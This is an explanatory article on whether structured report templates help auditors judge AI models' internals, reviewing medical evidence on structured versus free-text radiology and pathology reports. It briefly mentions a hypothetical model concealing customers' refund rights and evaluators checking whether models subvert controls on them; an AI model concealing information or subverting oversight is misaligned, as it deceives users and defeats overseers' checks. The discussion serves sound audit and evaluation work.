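# Does structured reporting of model internals improve human auditors' judgments?

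## Structured reports and the audit of a model's internals

Structured reporting is the practice of recording findings in a template with fixed headings or fields instead of in free-form prose. Radiologists and pathologists have compared the two for decades, because physicians often have to treat patients based on the report alone, without looking at the scan or tissue themselves. Similarly, people who study AI models now have to report model internals to auditors, who examine a model for hidden or unwanted behavior and report a judgment. Model internals are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output, together with what researchers can infer from them about what the network is doing. Whether auditors judge better with a structured report than with ordinary prose is an open question, and much of the relevant evidence comes from hospitals.

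Suppose a retailer uses a language model to answer its customers, and an auditor must decide whether the model has learned to hide from them that they can claim refunds. An analyst has run 200 conversations through the model and examined its internals. In one version of the audit, the analyst sends a page of prose, which mentions in its third paragraph that a pattern associated with withholding information appeared in 31 conversations. In the other version, the analyst fills in a form with separate fields for the number of conversations, the pattern and the conclusion. The analyst knows the same things in both versions, but the auditor may learn different things from the form than from the prose, and may reach a different verdict.

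### Free-text, structured and synoptic reports

A free-text report is prose that its author writes or dictates in any order. A structured report follows a template with fixed headings or fields, and sometimes fixed answer choices. Pathologists use a strict kind, the synoptic report, in which each required item appears beside its answer. The College of American Pathologists, which sets the rules laboratories must meet for its accreditation, gives "Tumor size: 5.5 cm" as the pattern to follow in its *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018). Pathologists may still word the answers themselves, put the items in any order and add other items.

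Two of the nine sample reports in that document fail the definition. One describes a colon tumor in a few short lines, omits some required items and does not pair the rest with answers. The other describes a kidney cancer in two dense paragraphs and includes every required item, including grade, size, margins, lymph nodes and stage. It fails only because a reader has to find each answer in running text. A template usually changes both what a report contains and how the page presents it, and the kidney report shows that these two changes can be separated.

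*Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review of 63 studies (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021), classifies structured reports differently, into two levels. At level 1, the template fixes the layout with headings or a checklist, but the radiologist still words the findings. At level 2, the software also fixes much of the content. The radiologist picks an entry from a drop-down menu or clicks through a decision tree, and the program inserts the matching text. Some level 2 programs turn the clicks into full sentences, so a report can look like prose even though the radiologist wrote hardly any of it. The review found 44 studies of level 1 and 19 of level 2.

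In the refund case, a level 1 form would have a heading such as "Pattern found" with a blank space under it. A level 2 form would have a menu of answers instead. The options on the menu matter because an analyst with unclear evidence who could choose only "present" or "absent" would have to claim more certainty than the evidence supported. CAP's sample reports include the answers "Equivocal" and "Cannot be determined".

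Nobel and colleagues also distinguish structured reporting from standardized reporting, which concerns vocabulary and scales. For instance, radiologists share a set of criteria for judging how solid tumors respond to treatment, and they can apply it in free text as easily as in a template. The same distinction applies to reports on a model's internals. Two analysts filling in a field headed "Deception" could mean different things by the word, and a team that had agreed on a definition could use it without a template.

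Cancer Care Ontario's *Synoptic Pathology Reporting* uses a finer scale of six levels. They run from narrative text in a single field, through a synoptic-like layout and drop-down menus, to separate data fields with standardized language, and then to shared codes that let computer systems exchange the results. When the agency began counting, 45% of hospitals sent narrative reports. By the end of the count, every hospital had reached level 6. Much of what the upper levels add serves registries and computers, and a surgeon reading the page might notice no difference between levels 5 and 6. A study that finds structured data easier to store or search therefore doesn't show that people understand it better.

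### Two people and three outcomes

A report's format can affect both its writer, the person or system that records the findings, and its reader, who makes decisions based on them. CAP lists separate expected benefits for each. Pathologists should produce more complete and accurate reports more easily, and clinicians should extract data from them faster and with fewer mistakes. But a format that suits one can harm the other. In the same document, CAP allows pathologists to submit a completed checklist, which presumably saves them some retyping, but discourages them from doing so because clinicians can easily misread the checklist.

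A template's effects on writers and on readers have to be tested in different experiments. A researcher can test the effect on writers by giving the same scans to people who report in different formats and comparing their reports. Testing the effect on readers requires keeping the findings constant, varying only the presentation and comparing what readers conclude. A hospital that compares its reports from before and after it introduced a template doesn't isolate either effect. Many of the studies in Nobel and colleagues' review have this problem because their templates came with lists of 12, 14 or 17 key items. If the new reports are more useful, the improvement may come entirely from the list rather than the layout.

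This matters little to the hospital, which wants better reports and can adopt the whole package. It matters more to an auditor who will receive a fixed set of findings about a model and wants to know how they should be presented. The reviewers also judged the overall level of the medical evidence to be low, and gave their highest grade to only one study, which had a randomized design.

Studies of report formats measure three main outcomes. Accuracy is agreement with a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth, such as what a surgeon finds during an operation. It applies to both the report and the reader's judgment, and one can be accurate when the other is not. Completeness is the share of required items that a report contains. Reader burden is the time and mental effort a reader needs to get the answer from the report.

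Completeness is the easiest of these to measure, since anyone with the list can count the empty fields, and software can do it quickly. Cancer Care Ontario tracks five routine indicators from its pathology data: the rate of synoptic reporting, the completeness of reports, and three that concern surgical results and turnaround time. None of them measures whether a second pathologist looking at the same tissue would have given the same answers. Checking that would take expert time for each case.

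The refund case shows how far completeness and accuracy can drift apart. Suppose the analyst's form has six required fields and comes back like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Behavior under examination | Concealing refund rights |
| Conversations examined | 200 |
| Internal pattern found | Yes, labeled "withholding information" |
| Conversations with the pattern | 31 |
| Strength of the pattern | High |
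| Conclusion | Consistent with concealment |

Every field has a true answer, but in 29 of the 31 conversations the customer had asked for another customer's address, and the model refused, as the retailer had told it to. The other two did concern refunds, and in both the model explained the policy correctly. The form has no field for any of this. The report scores six out of six, yet an auditor who relies on it will probably judge the model at fault after a minute's reading.

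Suppose the analyst writes prose instead and mentions in passing that most of the hits involved requests for addresses, but forgets to state how many conversations were in the sample or how strong the pattern was. That report contains only four of the six items, but it would still lead a careful auditor to the right answer. A hurried auditor might miss the remark. The form's designer could add a seventh field for other explanations, but would first have to realize that the field was needed, which is easier once the mistake has been made.

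### From the scan to the activations

A language model splits text into pieces, roughly words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each piece, often several thousand numbers long. This list is called an activation, and it depends on context. For example, the activation for the word "bank" will differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. By comparing many activations, researchers can work out some of the information that the model has drawn from the text.

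Nobody can audit a model by reading its activations directly, because they consist of unlabeled numbers and there are too many of them. A 1,000-token conversation run through a 50-layer model produces 50,000 activations. At 5,000 numbers each, that makes 250 million numbers. Interpretability tools convert activations into labels, descriptions or answers to questions, and a human analyst may then choose which of these outputs to pass on.

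In the comparison with medicine, the activations correspond to the scan, the tool or the analyst who runs it to the radiologist, and the auditor to the referring physician, who ordered the scan and must decide what to do about the patient. The physician and the auditor both depend on a reading of material that they cannot easily read themselves. But an auditor seldom has evidence as reliable as the tissue that a surgeon can often use to check the radiologist's reading.

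The roles of writer and reader are also less settled than in a hospital. An auditor who runs the tools personally fills both roles, and a form may then serve mainly as a reminder of what to look for. Most auditors also write their own report for the developer, a board or the public. A format that helps the auditor judge a model may not help a legislator who later reads the auditor's conclusions.

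### Who audits frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have for some time invited outside researchers to test their models for safety problems. In the autumn of 2026, two of them began to bring these researchers inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that evaluators led by the consulting firm's AI business would work within the laboratory, with access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on similar terms. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

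Anthropic says it needs outside evaluators because it can't publish all the information behind its safety decisions. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has six people in the company's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

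OpenAI followed on November 16, 2026, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

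Goodfire is the assessor assigned to analyze model internals. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training, and their main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The readers of these reports will mostly be specialists who can ask the writer a question or go back to the model, so they need less from a report than an outside auditor does.

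Whether assessors have enough access is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's terms do not amount to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A good report format can show which evidence the auditor did not see, though it cannot make up for that missing evidence.

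Some evaluators are already trying to do that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a paragraph on what Anthropic had the right to redact, followed by a prose summary. Apollo Research plans two reports, each with its methods, conclusions, limitations and the questions it could not assess, which comes close to a level 1 template. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 gives some structure to the account of how evaluators worked, but does not tell them how to present what they found about a model. Marking redactions clearly also does not replace the missing information. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the omissions from another METR report make it hard for others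 to verify.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. A standard would have to handle findings like those in the opening sentence of METR's summary, where METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low but also thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. If a form put those two judgments in separate fields, a hurried reader could take away only one of them.

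Someone also has to decide which fields a structured report should contain. Ontario's hospitals could adopt CAP's checklists because a committee of cancer specialists had already drawn them up from published research. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has not reached that stage. She says that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Anyone who designs a template for auditors today has to choose the required items without that kind of agreement among experts.

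## Counts of what reports leave out, before and after templates

Researchers have often counted the items missing from medical reports, usually by comparing a hospital's reports from before and after it adopted a template. In nearly all of these studies, the reports that used a template left out fewer items. But nearly all of the studies were observational. The researchers did not assign formats at random, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the difference.

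### Cancer reports with and without a template

Sluijter, van Lonkhuijzen and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of implementing synoptic pathology reporting in cancer diagnosis*, reviewed 33 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured overall completeness, here meaning the share of reports that contain every mandatory item, and 13 of those found an increase. In the exception, the template followed a restricted CAP list that lacked specific codes for tissue type, which pathologists could include when writing prose.

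Pathologists who wrote prose already gave the tumor type, depth of invasion and lymph node counts in more than 90% of colorectal cancer reports. They often left out whether the cancer had reached the cut edges of the tissue or had entered blood vessels or nerves, and most of what templates added was this information.

Templates may also change what pathologists do before they write. In all five colorectal studies that counted lymph nodes, pathologists found more nodes on average in the removed tissue after the template was introduced. The international guideline is to examine at least 12, because a pathologist who examines only a few can miss the spread of the cancer. The increase means that either the pathologists searched harder or the surgeons removed more tissue.

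Sluijter and colleagues warn that journals may have published favorable results more readily than unfavorable ones. They also call all 33 studies observational, although the title of one, a British study from 2002, describes a randomized controlled trial.

Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues at the University of Bern compared 200 synoptic reports with 200 narrative ones, half on lung cancer and half on colon cancer, in *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* (2023). The synoptic reports contained 98% of the mandatory items and the narrative reports 77%. Most of the gain came from the lung cancer reports, where completeness rose from 65% to 98%. For example, only 9% of the narrative lung reports stated whether there was one tumor or several, compared with 98% of the synoptic ones.

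The colon reports had much less room to improve, because the pathologists had already been dictating them from a template. Including optional items, the narrative colon reports were 93% complete and the synoptic ones 97%. Every item on the old template appeared in more than 90% of the narrative reports, while the three items missing from it appeared in 13% or fewer. This suggests that completeness depended mostly on having a list of items to cover, and much less on whether the report was laid out as prose or in synoptic form.

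Some of the added items are probably negative findings. A pathologist who sees a single tumor may not write that there is only one. The 2026 audit *Impact of a Structured MRI Reporting Template* describes the same habit in radiologists, who sometimes left important negative findings out of free-text reports on rectal cancer. With a template, the average completeness score rose from 58.6% to 91.3%, although the audit covered only 30 reports of each kind and included no statistical test. Negative findings are worth stating because readers otherwise can't tell whether something was absent or not checked, but adding them is a smaller improvement than the percentages suggest.

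Reports can also improve without a template. Baranov, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2019), in *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, used Dutch national records on operations for esophageal and stomach cancer. After the template's introduction in 2014, 97.0% of 1,311 synoptic reports contained every standard item, against 56.4% of 1,148 narrative reports from the same period. Among narrative reports on esophageal cancer, which did not use the template, the share that were complete had risen from 48.7% in 2012 and 2013 to 65.7% after its introduction. Baranov and colleagues mention several other influences, including the concentration of surgery in fewer hospitals and feedback from a national audit. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed their effects with the template's.

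A study can avoid much of this problem by having the same person report the same procedure in both formats. Bärhold, Wolpert and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured panendoscopy reports improve report completeness and documentation time*, with three surgeons and 64 panendoscopies, which are examinations of the throat, windpipe and esophagus for tumors. After each one, the surgeon dictated a free-text report and then clicked through a decision tree to produce a structured one. The researchers scored 32 reports of each kind on a 32-point scale. The structured reports averaged 82% and the free-text reports 66%.

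The surgeons spent about as long filling in the template (251 seconds) as dictating and correcting the free-text report (259 seconds), but each dictation also took a typist almost six minutes. However, the surgeons always did the free-text report first, so they had already gone through the case once when they opened the template. Some of them had also helped design the template.

Later reviews have not changed the overall conclusion. *Implementation of Synoptic Reports in Enhancing Documentation Practices in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* (2026) describes the evidence as consistently favorable for adult cancer surgery but limited and fragmented for operations on children.

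### How strong the radiology evidence is

In radiology, Nobel and colleagues graded the 63 papers they reviewed on a three-level scale. Level A is for randomized trials, level C is for expert opinion, which they excluded, and level B covers everything in between. The one trial that reached level A found no improvement in completeness or accuracy. The reviewers could not pool the results of the rest because the studies differed too much in design and in the outcomes they measured. They also found no study that compared two kinds of structured report.

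In two of the listed studies, reports became more complete, but accuracy changed little or not at all. Radiologists who used a template for CT scans of inflammatory bowel disease reported more of the key features, with minimal effect on accuracy. A checklist for neck scans after an injury helped radiologists miss fewer findings other than fractures, but they missed fractures as often as they did without it.

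### Errors in prefilled templates

Some templates come partly filled in, with standard statements that the radiologist can keep, edit or delete. This saves dictation, but a sentence such as "The lungs are clear" may remain in the report after the radiologist has described a nodule.

In *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (2014), Hawkins, Hall and colleagues looked for errors of this kind at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. In a 2012 study, Hawkins and other colleagues had compared freely dictated reports with reports made from templates prefilled with patient and exam details. According to Nobel and colleagues, prefilling alone affected neither the error rate nor the dictation time.

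In the 2014 study, two radiologists checked 644 reports made with a new set of templates against the dictation recordings. Of these reports, 26% had a non-grammatical error, down from 33% in an earlier sample. Template statements that contradicted the radiologist's findings remained in 0.8% of the new reports, down from 3.9%. Omissions that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence fell from 3.5% to 1.2%.

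According to *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the earlier reports had also come from standard templates, so the study compared carefully built templates with plainer ones. The department had spent 18 months building the new set, but 37% of the new reports still contained some kind of error, and nonsense errors became more frequent. The two radiologists checked only whether the text matched the dictation, so if a radiologist misread a scan and dictated the mistake clearly, the report would count as free of errors.

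Template design also affected error rates in a comparison of four thyroid ultrasound templates by Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues. Radiologists made the fewest reporting errors with the most advanced template, which automated steps of the scoring system they use to decide what to do about a thyroid nodule. A template can prevent arithmetic mistakes by doing the sum, but it can't correct a radiologist's wrong description of the nodule.

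### When the template and the score share a list

Researchers often score reports against the same list of items that was used to build the template. Suppose a researcher turns each item on CAP's list into a field, then counts how many of CAP's items the old and new reports contain. This comparison favors the new reports, because the people who wrote the old ones never had the form. If the software also rejects reports with empty fields, every structured report will score 100%, whether its answers are right or wrong.

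Most of the studies above have some version of this circularity. In Bern, the CAP protocols supplied both the template's fields and the scoring list. In *Structured Reporting in Sleep Medicine*, Bahr-Hamm, Gouveris and colleagues (2025) compared 25 free-text with 25 structured reports on patients with suspected sleep apnea and found a rise from 54.2% to 88%. Two board-certified sleep specialists developed the template, and two board-certified sleep specialists developed the scoring form. Nobel and colleagues point to a further risk in radiology, where the experts who chose a template's items sometimes scored the resulting reports themselves and could easily find the improvement they expected.

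A template doesn't guarantee complete reports, though, because people can ignore it or leave parts of it blank. *State of the art in abdominal MRI structured reporting* (2020) describes a radiology department whose rectal cancer template was voluntary. The share of reports with every key feature rose from zero to only 41%. The sleep study also suggests that a form people have to work through prevents more omissions than a list they may consult. The doctors who wrote free text had access to a departmental procedure that listed the key points, but they still left out almost half of the items.

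A researcher could reduce the circularity by asking specialists who have not seen the template to write the scoring list. Their list might include items that the template lacks, and the structured reports could then lose points for omitting them.

### A finding without a field

Suppose a hospital compares 100 free-text reports on lung cancer with 100 structured ones. Each report should contain 20 required items, or 2,000 per group. In each group, five patients also have signs of tuberculosis in the tissue around the tumor. Their doctors need to know this before starting any chemotherapy that could weaken the immune system, but the template has no field for it. Pathologists writing free text mention the infection in four of the five cases. Those using the template fill in its fields but add a remark about the infection in only one case.

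| | Free-text reports | Structured reports |
|---|---|---|
| Required items present, out of 2,000 | 1,540 (77%) | 1,960 (98%) |
| Tuberculosis mentioned, out of 5 patients | 4 | 1 |
| Items present if tuberculosis counts as an item, out of 2,005 | 1,544 (77%) | 1,961 (98%) |

Completeness has risen by 21 percentage points, but three more patients may receive dangerous treatment. Adding tuberculosis to the scoring list hardly helps, as the last row shows, because the score weights the infection the same as the name of the surgical procedure. Someone would have to look at these five patients separately to notice the loss, and would need a reason to do so.

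In the Bern study, the only item that became less common was the optional "Additional pathologic findings", which fell from 86% to 59% of lung reports and from 62% to 59% of colon reports. Pathologists using the template were supposed to delete this line if it did not apply. Schaad and colleagues think this may have led them to drop findings that had no clinical significance, in which case the omissions did patients no harm. But a count of filled-in lines cannot show whether pathologists also left out important findings.

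A template can also distort a finding instead of omitting it. Bärhold and colleagues point out that surgeons who cannot find the right option may choose a similar one, which can make the report imprecise or wrong. That answer could still be scored as complete. Their template allowed free text at any stage, partly for this reason.

Structured reports do not always omit more unexpected findings than free-text reports. In *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* (2024), structured reports on abdominal CT scans were more likely than free-text ones to cover most of the organs, including incidental findings, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. A template that covers each organ in turn may lead radiologists to report more unexpected findings than one built around a single disease. However, the hospital's own radiologists wrote 77% of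 the structured reports and only 54% of the free-text ones, and an outside service wrote the rest, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether better reports lead to better care

The tuberculosis example is deliberately unfavorable to templates. In practice, specialists require items because treatment depends on them, so a missing required item will usually matter more than a missing remark. A circular score therefore still measures something useful if the list behind it is good. According to *Completeness of pathology reports in stage II colorectal cancer*, doctors use five features to identify high-risk stage II colon cancers: the depth of the tumor, its grade, its spread into small vessels, perforation of the bowel and the state of the lymph nodes. If the report omits one of them, an oncologist may have to guess or go back to the pathologist.

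This reply is strong where such a list exists, but the counts weaken it for some items. Pathologists already reported depth and lymph nodes reliably in prose, so a template could add little there. They often left out spread into vessels, and there the template probably did help doctors choose a treatment. Perforation is harder to interpret. It appeared in only 13% of the narrative colon reports in Bern and in 99% of the synoptic ones, but a pathologist who saw a hole in the bowel would probably have mentioned it in either format. The reply is weaker still for model internals, which have no agreed list yet.

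Few of these studies followed patients to see whether their care changed. Baranov and colleagues concluded that more complete reports did not seem to directly affect the treatment that patients with esophageal or stomach cancer received after surgery. Bahr-Hamm and colleagues state that their comparison allows no conclusions about the quality or success of treatment.

Results were more encouraging in Australia, where several hospitals introduced synoptic reports for an ultrasound procedure that doctors perform through the airways. *Synoptic Reporting Improves Quality of Endobronchial Ultrasound (EBUS)* (2026) found that both the reports and the measures of diagnostic performance improved. But the study compared periods before and after the change, and its authors warn that other developments over time may have contributed. They also had to take the outcomes from the reports themselves, without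 an independent check on how well the doctors had performed the procedure.

*Operative Standards for Cancer Surgery* (Wang, Welch and Dossett, 2024) explains how such improvements can mislead. In 2020, the body that accredits more than 1,500 American cancer hospitals introduced six standards for surgery, along with synoptic reports to record whether doctors met them. Surgeons assess their own work on four of the six, so a surgeon might report having removed every lymph node that could be felt when some remained. Outcomes might also improve because cancer care overall is getting better. Surgeons might even follow a standard more closely without benefiting patients, because the standard has no bearing on how the cancer develops.

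Survival rates at each cancer stage can improve even when no patient lives longer. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with stage II cancer survive for five years, as do 40 of 100 patients with stage III. Pathologists then begin to examine more lymph nodes and find cancer in the nodes of 20 patients whom they would previously have placed in stage II. These patients now count as stage III, and 12 of them survive. Survival rises from 80% to 85% in stage II (68 of 80) and from 40% to 43% in stage III (52 of 120). Overall, 120 of the 200 patients still survive. Since the templates in Sluijter and colleagues' review were associated with higher node counts, a hospital that judged its template by survival at each stage could be misled in this way.

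Because all the accredited hospitals had to adopt the six standards, none could serve as a comparison group. For future standards, Wang and colleagues propose choosing at random which hospitals start early. The accrediting body already collects data on cancer outcomes from all of them, so it could compare patients in the two groups before the late hospitals start.

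## Experiments on the people who write the reports

Researchers have to check reports against a reference standard to find out whether templates make findings more correct, not just more complete. The experiments that did this had sharply different results. In one, accuracy scores were about six times as high with a template as without, and in another they were slightly lower with a template.

Some of the disagreement arises because a template can affect a report in two ways. It can change what writers notice in a scan, because they look for the items on the template, and it can change how faithfully they record what they notice. An experiment that gives people a scan and grades their reports measures both effects together.

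### Recording findings that the writer already knows

Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, came close to isolating the recording step. They asked 34 radiology residents to report 25 brain MRI scans of patients with a suspected stroke. All of them dictated free text the first time. Four months later they reported the same scans again, 16 by dictation and 18 with software that built sentences from menus. In an example from Health Imaging's news article on the study, *Radiology*, choosing "small," "globus pallidus," "left" and "infarct" produces the sentence "A small infarct is present in the left globus pallidus."

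Before reporting each case, the residents watched a video in which Johnson went through the scan and explained her interpretation. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*, they watched the videos in both phases so that their diagnoses would not differ. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's press release *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) also describes the task as reporting a staff physician's interpretation. The residents had therefore just heard the right answers, and their scores depended mainly on how well they wrote them down.

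With the software, the average completeness score fell from 68.7 to 54.3 out of 100, and accuracy fell from 91.5 to 88.7. The residents who dictated both times improved a little, from 67.8 to 71.7 in completeness and from 91.4 to 92.4 in accuracy. Relative to them, the residents who used the software lost about 18 points in completeness and 4 in accuracy. The review by Nobel and colleagues gives only this trial its top grade but lists it as finding no improvement, which understates the decline.

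The menus contained every feature that counted toward the grade, but the residents had to open each topic and pick a phrase from a list, and they evidently left many topics unopened. Only eight of the 18 answered a survey afterward. Their most common complaints were that the software took too long and restricted what they could report, although six of the eight liked the idea of structured reporting.

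The study has some unusual strengths. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers assigned the residents to the two groups at random and took the grading criteria from a survey of 85 clinicians, so the template's designers did not also choose what counted as a good report. But Johnson graded the reports herself and could presumably recognize the software's stock sentences. She had expected the software to produce better reports, though, so any bias would probably have favored it.

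The residents had dictated throughout their training but had used the software for two months at most. They might have done better with more practice or less awkward software, and the company that made it had closed by the time the results came out. The trial shows that a form can lose information its writer already has, but not that forms usually do. It is still the closest medical parallel to an analyst passing on an interpretability tool's on-screen output to an auditor.

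### An accuracy score that includes omissions

A larger trial produced the opposite result. In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*, Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 128 participants in German ultrasound courses, nearly all of them residents, to write reports in free text or fill in an online template. Each participant received two cases, with a patient history and ultrasound images, from a set of ten that included cysts, tumors and salivary stones. The structured reports averaged 72.4% for completeness and 77.3% for accuracy, compared with 20.5% and 12.5% for the free-text reports.

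The scoring method suggests that the free-text reports' accuracy of 12.5% reflects omissions as well as errors, and not that seven out of every eight statements were wrong. For each case, specialists wrote a master report that described the disease and explicitly stated which other structures were normal. They divided it into items worth 30 to 37 points in total, and a report's accuracy was the percentage of those points it earned. A structure that the writer did not mention apparently earned nothing, so an omission would have lowered the score as much as an error.

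Suppose a case has 35 one-point items, of which seven describe a cyst and 28 state that other structures are normal. A doctor who describes the cyst perfectly in free text but mentions nothing else scores 20%. Another doctor could score 80% by marking all the healthy structures as normal on the template, even with everything about the cyst wrong. A surgeon about to operate on the cyst would much rather have the first doctor's report.

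Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that a report could score well without identifying all of the disease, and that this may have favored the template. They also state that their measure is not the same as diagnostic accuracy. In their defense, ultrasound specialists routinely record that a structure looks normal, and the instructions told everyone to report structures missing from the images as unremarkable. But reporting structures as unremarkable is much less work with a form that lists them than in prose.

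This explanation does not neatly fit the results for the free-text reports, where completeness and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If omissions lowered accuracy scores, more complete reports should usually have scored higher on accuracy too. Perhaps the accuracy score gave more weight to details of the disease, while the completeness score mostly rewarded mentions of healthy structures. The trial would be easier to interpret if it also gave the share of each report's statements that were correct.

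The template group also received training in the template, which may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of a difference of more than 50 percentage points. The template clearly led people to write down far more of what the experts wanted, but whether it helped them recognize a tumor or a cyst is unknown.

### Chest X-rays with an empty and a prefilled template

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnosis more directly. Eight people at University Hospital Aachen reported on the same 35 intensive care chest X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. Four were novices (two medical students and two residents early in their training), and four were residents with several years of experience. They typed free text in the first session, filled in a template in the second, and corrected a template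 prefilled by an AI model in the third.

The template had eight fields, which covered heart size, lung congestion, and fluid, opacities and collapsed tissue on each side. For most fields, participants chose a grade from none to severe. Six expert radiologists graded the same items, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

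kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a participant and the experts agree on 80% of the answers, and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 - 0.60) / (1 - 0.60), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study used a version for graded answers, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Confusing "none" with "severe," which are four steps apart, therefore counts 16 times as much as confusing "mild" with "moderate," which are one step apart.

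Average kappa was 0.58 with free text and 0.60 with the empty template, a difference small enough to be chance. With the prefilled template it rose to 0.71. The averages conceal a difference between the two groups:

| | Free text | Empty template | AI-prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Kappa, experienced residents | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Findings missed, novices | 78 | 37 | 36 |
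| Findings missed, experienced residents | 59 | 70 | 53 |
| False alarms, novices | 196 | 291 | 161 |
| False alarms, experienced residents | 175 | 160 | 150 |
| Seconds per X-ray, novices | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Seconds per X-ray, experienced residents | 62 | 24 | 19 |

With the empty template, the novices missed 41 fewer findings than in free text but raised 95 more false alarms, so they made more mistakes overall if each answer counts only as present or absent. Their kappa did not change, possibly because many of the false alarms were for mild findings, which the weighting penalizes less. The experienced residents shifted slightly in the other direction. A novice who sees a separate field for each kind of abnormality may expect the X-ray to contain some of them.

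That result is more surprising because every field in the empty template was already set to "none" or "normal." One would expect this default to cause more misses, since a participant who skips a field records a healthy finding. It also makes every report complete from the start, so nobody can tell afterward whether the writer checked for fluid and saw none or never looked. In the example of the retailer's model, a field for other explanations that started at "none" would have the same flaw, because the auditor would assume the analyst had checked for them when the analyst may not have.

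#### What the participants looked at

An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. While writing free text, the novices spent an average of 28.4 seconds per case looking at the X-ray and 13.6 seconds looking at the report. With the empty template, they spent 16.5 and 5.8 seconds. The X-ray's share of their viewing time rose from 68% to 74%, which Khoobi and colleagues present as a benefit of the template, but the novices spent about 40% less time looking at the X-ray. With the prefilled template, that time fell to 8.8 seconds, and only this drop from free text was statistically significant. The experienced residents looked at the X-ray for six to eight seconds in all three sessions and saved time mainly on the report.

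Participants using the template also concentrated on the regions it asked about, and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. The hospital's usual template has space for free text on bones, soft tissue and air trapped around the lung, but the version in the experiment did not. The experts' grades did not cover these findings either, so missing a broken rib would not have changed a participant's score.

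A small pilot by Harris and colleagues, which Khoobi and colleagues discuss, found the opposite effect on gaze, with templates shifting radiologists' gaze from the images to the report in five brain MRI cases. Templates also slowed them down. Those radiologists dictated their free text, so they could keep looking at the scan. In Aachen everyone typed, which may have made free text seem slower and more distracting than it would be in a department that dictates.

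The participants also used the three formats in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they reached the templates. Khoobi and colleagues argue that if participants had remembered the X-rays, their accuracy would have improved in the second session, and it did not. This argument is reasonable for accuracy, but practice could still explain part of the time saved.

Templates have also saved time in routine work, though much less. *Effect of standardized reporting template on turnaround times* (Mehta, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) studied on-call residents who read urgent MRI scans for pressure on the spinal cord. According to Radiology Business' *Standardized reporting templates reduce residents' on-call turnaround times*, the time to a preliminary reading fell from 54 to 47 minutes after the department introduced a template, and detection rates stayed the same.

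#### Why people with the AI did worse than the AI

On the same 35 X-rays, the AI model alone reached a kappa of 0.81. Participants would have matched that by accepting every suggestion, but they averaged 0.71, so on the whole their corrections made the reports worse.

The researchers had introduced the model as a work in progress that could make mistakes, and six of the eight participants said afterward that they had little trust in it. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that this distrust led participants to reject some of the model's correct answers. The comparison may also overstate the model's ability, because it was trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital, which radiologists there had graded on the same items. This gave it far more examples than a medical student would have seen of where those radiologists draw the line between a mild and a moderate finding.

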